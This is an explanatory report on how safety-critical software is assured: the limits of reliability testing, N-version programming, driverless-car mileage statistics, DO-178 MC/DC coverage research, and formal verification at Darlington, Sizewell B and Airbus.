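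A program doesn't wear out, but it can still have a failure rate because the inputs it receives from the world vary randomly, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If each input has the same small chance of triggering a fault, failures follow the formula above.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for ways around the problem. They used a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years to see the first failure.

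A possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, record how much the failure rate drops, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the final bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

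Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out would require another long run without failure.

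### Why separate versions fail together

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a part. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

Using several versions of a program is attractive because, if they fail independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and calculate a very high reliability for the whole system. If each of three versions fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one run per second, this is about one system failure in 100 million hours.

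*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

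Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 shared failures.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at both universities made the shared mistakes.

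Versions can fail together even when their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If one input in 100 is difficult, and each version gets a tenth of the difficult ones wrong and all the others right, then each version fails once in 1,000 inputs. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000.

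Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that N-version programming might still improve reliability. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli reported that other experiments also found shared failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that separate versions help, but much less than they would if their failures were independent.

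Experiments can show that two versions don't fail independently, but they can't establish independence at the level an airliner needs, so better experiments won't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures, yet that rate could be hundreds of times worse than independence predicts. Language models have revived the issue by making it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes, but this doesn't make the versions' mistakes independent.

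### How many miles for a driverless car?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used similar statistics to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different safety claims with 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
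| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The first row applies only if there are no deaths. The second is much harder to meet because researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate that precisely. The third gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

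A larger fleet can drive the required miles sooner. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) noted that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks. But someone would have to allow those cars onto the road before this evidence of their safety existed.

A simpler answer is to count something more common than deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a system safety mailing list, argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when a computer is driving. Testers could then count crashes, and about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than people. This works if driverless cars crash in much the same ways as human drivers. A car that avoided minor bumps but occasionally, at full speed, failed to detect a pedestrian could crash less often than human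 drivers and still kill more people.

Ten years later there is enough driving to test the idea. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95 per cent fewer involving serious injury or death. The second figure means roughly three crashes instead of 58. Waymo adjusted the human figures for unreported crashes in the first comparison but not the second, so the 95 per cent doesn't depend on that adjustment.

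Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the first row of the table, but that row requires miles without a death, and Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The figures are strong evidence about injuries but don't establish the death rate. The human driving data used for comparison also excludes motorways.

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large advantage on a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher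 than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. An earlier peer-reviewed study of more than 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Kalra and Paddock were right that testing could not prove very low failure rates in advance. Fleets have since produced much of the missing evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo treats this evidence as a retrospective check and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

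### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/r rule ignores everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate, and the test results revise it. Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for a test with no failures. In a simple version of their formula, the chance of running for a further t hours is

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t),

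where t₀ is the length of the test and b represents the prior belief, expressed as if it were extra hours of trouble-free running. An assessor who starts with no information sets b to zero. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system then has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The other 999,000 hours have to come from the assessor's prior belief about the system. The method is sound, but nearly all the confidence comes from that belief, which the assessor has to justify.

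A good record with earlier products doesn't justify enough confidence that a new one will have a very low failure rate. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

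Even a small doubt can also greatly raise a cautious estimate of the failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to turn an expert's belief into a cautious claim. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the expert cannot say how often the system would fail if that belief were wrong, the cautious assumption is that it would fail every time. The 1 per cent doubt then raises the estimate to about one failure in 100 demands.

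The more promising approach is to design the system so that two small probabilities can be multiplied. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby considered a complex main channel backed up by a second one, simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses how easy the calculation is. It does not assume that two faulty programs fail independently, but the assessor still needs good reasons for the 1 per cent figure, which have to come largely from the design of the backup and the checks on it.

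### Why regulators turned to design and process

Aviation's software guidance, DO-178, sets no numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote its explanation that no existing method of estimating the chance of remaining errors was trustworthy enough to use in certification. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft excluded software faults. Applicants instead show that they followed a disciplined process, which includes testing the code against coverage rules.

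British nuclear regulators instead limited how much reliability anyone could claim for software. Under draft guidance from 1991, assessors should never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can feasibly support that figure, since the 3/r rule calls for 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. A plant that needs better protection has to add separate safety systems, and its engineers have to show that these won't fail together.

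Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with the aviation approach because they thought it amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that couldn't demonstrate it. Others used the same mathematics to defend DO-178, reasoning that regulators shouldn't demand a number nobody could prove. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, took a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

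Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests practical. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that the doubt is then about the simulator and the program that checks each answer. They also complained that the industry had collected little evidence on whether its recommended practices worked. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. According to a report from the National Academies, even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

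The move to design and process therefore meant that researchers had to find out which kinds of testing, analysis and proof make dangerous faults less likely, and by how much, instead of measuring an extremely low failure rate directly.

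## Test coverage rules for aircraft software

DO-178, the aviation software guidance from the standards body RTCA, requires a thorough and expensive kind of test coverage called MC/DC for the most critical software. Researchers have spent more than thirty years studying how to achieve this coverage and whether it finds faults.

### Levels, objectives and tracing

The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Applicants may propose another means of compliance, but Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes the earlier DO-178B as the main route to approval for about two decades.

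A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems assigns each piece of software a level based on how much harm its failure could do. Software at higher levels has more objectives to meet. The table combines a summary of the levels from *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), a presentation from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, with the coverage objectives from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

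| Level | Effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, with loss of life | All requirements, every statement and decision, and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries | All requirements, every statement and decision |
| C | Major, with much smaller safety margins | All requirements, every statement |
| D | Minor, such as annoyance to the crew | High-level requirements |
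| E | None | Nothing |

For some objectives at the higher levels, someone other than the author must check the work. A programmer who has misread a requirement may well misread it again when testing the code.

Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into detailed low-level ones, then into code. They have to trace each stage back to the one before it, and each test back to a requirement. An auditor can then pick any line of code and ask why it exists and which test runs it. Cofer described the aim as showing that the software implements its requirements and nothing else.

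Cofer called DO-178B "primarily a quality document, not safety", since software can faithfully implement a dangerous requirement. He also noted that it gave no explicit reason for assigning particular objectives to particular levels. Meeting the objectives also does not produce a measured failure rate. Holloway, a NASA researcher, began writing out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, starting with its assumptions and its claims about test coverage.

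### Four tests instead of eight

Under DO-178, testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. They need the second step because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a traffic light monitor that can report red either when the red lamp is on or when neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. A tester working from the requirement doesn't know which version the programmer chose. Code that no test reaches may also do something that isn't in the requirements.

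Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once during testing. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision, meaning each individual true-or-false part, can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose that an imaginary airliner raises the panels that reduce lift after landing when "(A or B) and C" is true. A means that the left wheels are on the ground, B that the right wheels are, and C that the pilot has armed the system. There are eight combinations of A, B and C. Two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, would make each condition and the whole decision take both values, as in a similar example from Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)*. But a program that ignored B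 and C altogether would pass both. MC/DC needs four tests:

| Test | A | B | C | Panels rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | true | no |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |

- **A:** tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes.
- **B:** tests 2 and 3 differ only in B, and the outcome changes.
- **C:** tests 1 and 4 differ only in C, and the outcome changes.

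If the programmer had written "and" instead of "or", test 1 would give the wrong answer. Three conditions allow 256 truth tables, of which 255 are wrong here. The four tests expose 240 of the wrong tables, while the all-true and all-false pair exposes 192.

A programmer could plausibly use an "or" that means one or the other but not both, which is one of the 15 errors that the four tests miss. The tests would all pass, but the panels would stay down whenever both sets of wheels were on the ground, as they are after every normal landing. Any sensible test written from the requirements would catch this, so MC/DC works best when added to such tests.

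A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne systems. Roughly four-fifths had a single condition, so MC/DC required nothing beyond decision coverage for them. Two had at least 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

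### Research on the rule itself

MC/DC came from industry. In *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994), Chilenski of Boeing and Miller of the avionics maker Collins described a method for testing complicated logic in safety-critical programs. DO-178B had made MC/DC an objective two years earlier, so much of the later research was about how to comply.

Some decisions can't satisfy the original definition, which allows only one condition to change between the two tests in a pair. In "(X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B)", for example, changing X from zero to another number always flips both conditions that involve X. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001), written for the FAA, compared the original definition with two looser versions. The loosest, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change if they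 cannot affect the outcome. In the landing example, tests 2 and 4 would then also isolate C, because "A or B" stays true even though A and B both change.

Chilenski found that masking MC/DC detected errors almost as well as the original form and gave testers more ways to comply, so he recommended it as the standard. This finding is useful to a regulator because it made the rule easier to follow without making it much less effective.

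Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reported a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. They blamed part of the difficulty on a lack of published information. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins gave reviewers a five-step way to check an applicant's coverage claims without a software tool.

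Most firms prefer to have a tool measure coverage, and the FAA has tested whether three of these tools measure it correctly. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) brings the measurement to a widely used free compiler. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) gives a method for generating the minimum n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, each appearing once. The method reached full coverage every time it was tried on logic from the specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

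### Does MC/DC find faults?

Companies rarely publish their test results, so for years the industry argued about MC/DC with hardly any data. Dupuy and Leveson supplied some in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (2000). They studied the attitude control software, about 6,000 lines long, that kept a small scientific satellite called HETE-2 pointing the right way. They tested the software against its specification, measured coverage, and wrote more tests to cover what the first ones had missed.

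Most of the unexercised code handled errors, such as a failed sensor. In one new test, the program crashed while handling a bad magnetometer reading. The coverage analysis also exposed a mistake in how the software recorded whether the solar panels were open. Programmers had replaced a single yes-or-no value with one for each panel, but some of the code still checked the old value. The software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to turning, but the effect was too small to notice in the simulations.

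Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker coverage rule would not have been enough. They have less evidence for this than for the claim that measuring coverage helps. They acknowledge that decision coverage could also have revealed the solar panel error, and that a problem that only MC/DC exposed would have done no damage. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of the testing time, and the study didn't examine what more tests from the specification would have found with the same effort. Dupuy and Leveson also stress that they studied only one program.

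By the 2010s, tools could automatically generate tests that satisfied MC/DC. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues examined how well such tests found faults. They used four pieces of Rockwell Collins avionics software, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. They made 250 copies of each program, each with one deliberate fault. They then generated tests to satisfy MC/DC, removed the redundant ones, and compared the rest with random tests of the same total length.

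They repeated the experiment with observable MC/DC, a stricter rule that also requires a condition's effect to reach one of the program's outputs. The table shows the median percentage of faults found when testers checked only the program's outputs.

| Program | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Generated for observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
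| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| Infusion pump, main control | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 |

Random tests beat the MC/DC tests on all four avionics programs. The tool that generated the MC/DC tests did just enough to satisfy the rule, leaving most inputs at their default values and stopping after a step or two, often before an internal error could affect an output. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the gap shrank on the lateral guidance software and the first part of the cockpit display. It disappeared on the second part of the display, and the MC/DC tests did slightly better than the random ones on the vertical guidance software. Much of the docking and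 pump software's behavior occurred only after particular sequences of inputs, which random tests seldom produced. Observable MC/DC did better than random tests of the same length on all seven programs, but its tests are harder to generate.

The infusion pump also had ten real faults that its developers had since fixed. In its main control software, 1.8 per cent of the MC/DC tests revealed a fault, compared with 27.3 per cent of the random ones. In the alarm software, both figures were about 94 per cent, largely because one fault showed up in almost every random test. Many of the real faults were missing code, which measuring coverage can't reveal. For example, the pump had no way to handle requests to start and cancel an infusion that arrived together.

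Coverage was more useful for choosing among existing tests. Gay and colleagues picked random tests that together kept the MC/DC coverage of the whole random set. These found up to 7 per cent more faults in the avionics software than other random tests of the same length. They concluded that coverage works better as a check on tests than as a target for making them.

DO-178 already calls for tests based on the requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official clarifications that tests written from the code don't meet the objective. If the analysis finds unexercised code, any extra tests have to come from the requirements. The 2015 experiment therefore measured the effect of a shortcut, writing tests from the code, rather than the practice the rule intends. Gay and colleagues thought some testers would inevitably take the shortcut to save money.

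### The case for keeping the rule

Chilenski saw MC/DC mainly as a check on the development process. If good tests of the requirements leave some code unexercised, the programmers have probably made a decision that nobody wrote down. He argued that critics who complained about how few errors MC/DC found had misunderstood this purpose.

He illustrated this with a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. One programmer checks that the three lengths can form a triangle and then works out the type. Another works out the type first and then checks validity separately for each type. Tests that exercise the first program thoroughly can miss parts of the second, although both implement the same requirements. When tests missed code, Chilenski wanted engineers to improve the requirements and the way they derived tests, instead of writing a test just to reach the missed lines.

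The satellite study supports him, since several of the features that the original tests missed were not in the specification. But his defence also makes the rule harder to evaluate, because counting faults in individual programs won't show whether MC/DC improves how firms develop software. That would require comparing projects, using records that companies keep private.

### Tests written by AI

Language models can now write tests in bulk, and researchers often judge those tests by their coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined whether coverage is a fair measure. Eleven models, mostly from 2025, wrote 101,123 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. The models saw either the buggy version or the corrected one.

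With the corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage, which is closely related to decision coverage, also tended to catch more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). The relationship was weak among different sets of tests from the same model with the corrected code, and in every comparison with the buggy code.

The models sometimes treated a bug as the intended behaviour. One function was supposed to recognise identical text stored in different formats, but a bug made it return "false". After reading that code, a model wrote a test that required the answer "false". Such a test raises coverage, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the same warning about human testers, who tend to accept what the code does as correct. This is a good reason to derive the expected answers from the requirements. Newer models may be better at inferring what the programmer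 meant.

The problem also affects AI-written code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that test sets chosen for high coverage triggered faults in such code fairly often but detected few of them.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes two testing tools at Meta. One keeps an AI-written test only if it runs, passes reliably and raises coverage. This filter helps catch future mistakes, but it would discard a test that failed because the existing code was wrong. The other tool inserts faults of a chosen kind into a program and generates tests that detect them, so the tests have to do more than run the code.

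## Mathematical proof as evidence for approval

A test shows that a program works for the inputs tested. Formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware has a stated property, can cover every possible input. The techniques dated from the 1970s, and by the late 1980s they had a reputation for being oversold. Then the Canadian nuclear regulator demanded mathematical evidence about the shutdown software of a nearly finished power station.

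### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Darlington was the first Canadian plant to leave the shutdown decision entirely to software. The programs ran to about 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal, plus 6,000 lines of assembly language. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that the utility, Ontario Hydro, had expected computers to save it C$1 million.

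The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, said in 1982 that it had no objection in principle. It later complained that coding had begun before anyone issued a specification, and in 1987 its reviewers could not tell whether the software met its requirements. That year the Board hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who judged the software inadequate for a safety system and recommended restructuring it. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had performed well in testing and that rewriting it could introduce new mistakes.

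Asmis, who had run the division that decided whether to accept safety-critical software, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why a good test record wasn't enough for approval. If a containment building survives 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can assume that it will survive lower pressures too. But a program can give the right answer for two nearly identical inputs and the wrong one for an input between them, which is why Asmis called software testing "purely anecdotal".

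In January 1989 Parnas proposed, as a compromise, comparing the existing code with its requirements mathematically. One team rewrote the requirements as tables giving the correct output for every range of inputs. A second team worked backwards from the code and wrote tables of what each routine did, leaving out the intermediate steps. A third team checked whether the two sets of tables matched. The engineers then defended the results before the regulator in sessions chaired by an independent consultant.

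Suppose a reactor must shut down when its pressure reaches 10 units (the numbers here are invented). To stop the signal from flickering, the system keeps its previous decision when the pressure is between 9.8 and 10. For the shutdown condition, the programmer wrote "greater than 10" instead of "10 or more".

| Pressure | Requirement | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Shut down | Shut down |
| Exactly 10 | Shut down | Keep previous decision |
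| From 9.8 to just under 10 | Keep previous decision | Keep previous decision |
| Below 9.8 | Keep running | Keep running |

Tests at 9, 9.9 and 11 would all pass, but the tables differ in the second row. The analysts then have to decide whether the difference affects safety.

At Darlington, people did all this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. The work took about 35 person-years, with up to 30 people working at once. Alan Wassyng, a contractor hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders, although one of the systems had only about 2,500 executable lines.

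Estimates of the verification's cost vary widely. Craigen and colleagues put it at a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, or about C$4 million. Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, gives $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. Kelly worked on the project, but the $18 million seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year, which is far more labour than 35 person-years. The C$4 million estimate is probably closer for the verification alone.

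The delay cost Ontario Hydro more than the work did, because the company was paying C$20 million a month in interest on the station. The software dispute held up the licence for at least two or three months, and perhaps as long as a year, though Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the plant. The regulator allowed operation at 1 per cent of full power in November 1989, once the engineers had finished the first shutdown system, and at full power in February 1990.

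People involved disagreed about whether the exercise had made the plant safer. According to Parnas, the exercise exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues report that engineers changed the code in a few instances where safety was at issue. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), maintained that nobody had found a safety problem, and Kelly saw "no increase in safety". The clearer benefit was that the regulator could now review the software. Richard Taylor, who checked the proofs for the regulator and ended up writing many of his own, found the tables much easier to understand than the original mixture of English and informal code.

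The licence came with a demand that Ontario Hydro redesign the software, because any change to the existing version could mean repeating the whole verification. The utility began research projects on programming languages, fault tolerance and methods of checking software. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the resulting method. Engineers listed the changes they expected to make and confined each one to a single part of the program. They split the original comparison into two smaller ones, checking the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. They also proved results for ranges of constants, so adjusting a constant within its range needed no new proof.

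The regulator followed this work as it developed and agreed in principle with the method. At the end, it chose a slice of the finished software and examined it closely. The developers couldn't predict which slice it would choose, so they had to do all the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues consider the method a lasting success, though Wassyng worked on the original verification. The early agreement on evidence is a strong point in the method's favour, because the worst costs at Darlington came from arguing about the evidence after the plant was built.

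### Sizewell B's second line of defence

Britain faced a similar problem with the Sizewell B reactor. The software in its primary protection system was about 100,000 lines long, several times the size of Darlington's. But Sizewell B also had a secondary protection system that did not use computers, whereas both of Darlington's shutdown systems relied on software.

In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, an energy minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case. Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed the code extensively. It used a tool called MALPAS to compare procedures with their specifications through static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It also planned dynamic tests, which run the program, on representative equipment in the second half of 1992. *Dynamic testing of the primary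 protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the test rig, which Rolls-Royce and Associates developed.

Some computing experts remained unconvinced. The British Computer Society sent an open letter about the system, and Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, questioned in The Independent whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric's manager for control equipment replied that the overall safety case did not need the software to work perfectly. In March 1993, the inspectorate said it was already dealing with every safety issue in the letter, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system (Hansard, 1993).

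The manager's reply was reasonable. With a second system of a different kind, Nuclear Electric did not need to claim that the software was more reliable than the British limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. It had to build and justify the second system, but it could admit some doubt about the first.

### Checking every input at once

In aviation, Airbus used analysers that could check a large program automatically. Many of them rely on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot invented in the 1970s. Instead of running a program on particular values, the analyser works out a range or other description that includes every value each variable could take. Consider a program of four lines:

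1. Read x from a sensor that gives values from 0 to 10.
2. Set a to 100 ÷ (x + 1).
3. Set y to 10 − x.
4. Set b to 100 ÷ (x + y).

Dividing by zero could crash the program. In line 2, x lies between 0 and 10, so the divisor lies between 1 and 11. The analyser has therefore proved that the line never divides by zero, whatever the reading.

In line 3, y also lies between 0 and 10. For line 4, the analyser adds the two ranges and gets a divisor between 0 and 20. This range includes zero, so the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is false because x + y is always 10, but the two separate ranges don't record that y depends on x. A more precise analyser would also track the sum of the two variables, but this takes more computing time.

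An analyser is sound if it never reports that a property is true when it may be false. It must therefore raise an alarm whenever it can't rule out an error, and engineers have to investigate each alarm. The practical difficulty is reducing false alarms without missing real errors.

The Cousots and their colleagues developed an analyser called Astrée for this purpose. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) describes their tests on a control program of 132,000 lines of C. The analyser they started from gave 1,200 false alarms, which they cut to 11 by adding better ways of tracking how variables relate and how numbers behave in digital filters. Later in 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as division by zero or numbers too large to store. The analysis raised no false alarms and took about 80 minutes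 on a desktop computer.

That result doesn't show that the software flies the aircraft correctly, since a program can run without crashing and still move the rudder the wrong way. For some critical software, Airbus also proves that individual functions do what their requirements specify. An engineer writes down what must be true before and after a function runs. A tool turns these conditions and the code into logical statements, and a theorem prover tries to prove them. For part of the A380's software, Airbus used these proofs instead of testing individual functions.

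Timing is also hard to verify by testing. Flight software repeats its calculations in fixed cycles and must finish each cycle before the next begins. The longest time seen in tests may not be the longest possible, because a modern processor's speed depends on what it has just run. Analysis tools use the compiled program and a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on the running time. *Formal Methods in Aerospace* (Wiels) reports that the industry used abstract interpretation to check timing, memory use and the absence of run-time errors for software at DO-178 levels A to C. The industry was also experimenting with model checking, which explores every state a design can reach, but had not yet received certification credit for it.

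Wiels lists five conditions that Airbus set for using a formal method. The method had to be sound, save money, work on unaltered programs, be usable by ordinary engineers on ordinary computers, and fit into the existing DO-178B process. Only soundness is a mathematical condition, and the Darlington method would have failed at least the requirement to save money.

### How a proof earns credit

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative to the usual evidence. When the industry and regulators revised it in 2011, they added a supplement, DO-333, on using formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus and Dassault successfully applied this approach.

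Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out the draft requirements in 2010. An applicant has to show three things about a method:

- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The analysis is sound.
- Every assumption is stated and justified.

In the four-line program, the proof for line 2 assumes that the sensor always reads between 0 and 10. If a broken sensor returned −1, the divisor would be zero and the program could crash, even though the analyser had worked correctly. The applicant would have to prove that such a reading can't reach the program, or add a check that rejects it.

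Many useful tools aren't sound, meaning that a program may still contain bugs of the kind they look for when they report none. *Looking for needles in haystacks* (Stroud, 2026) describes applying static analysis to software in systems that have already been certified. Some of these systems may fail dangerously only about once in a hundred years of operation, so tests are unlikely to reveal the bugs responsible. Finding such bugs is valuable, but credit under DO-333 depends on showing that none of the specified kind remain.

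Because a proof doesn't involve running the program, DO-333 also needed another way to expose the gaps that coverage rules such as MC/DC reveal. Applicants using proof have to show that they have fully verified each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't, and that the program has no unexplained code.

Engineers usually prove properties of the source code they write, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. For a proof about the source code to replace tests of the machine code, the applicant has to show that compilation preserves the property. Even then, Brown and colleagues expected tests of the software on the real hardware to remain compulsory.

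NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work out what mathematical evidence for approval might look like. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system. It gives applicants and officials concrete examples to copy or criticise. But Cofer and Miller did not attempt a complete certification, so their studies are weak evidence of how an authority would treat a real application.

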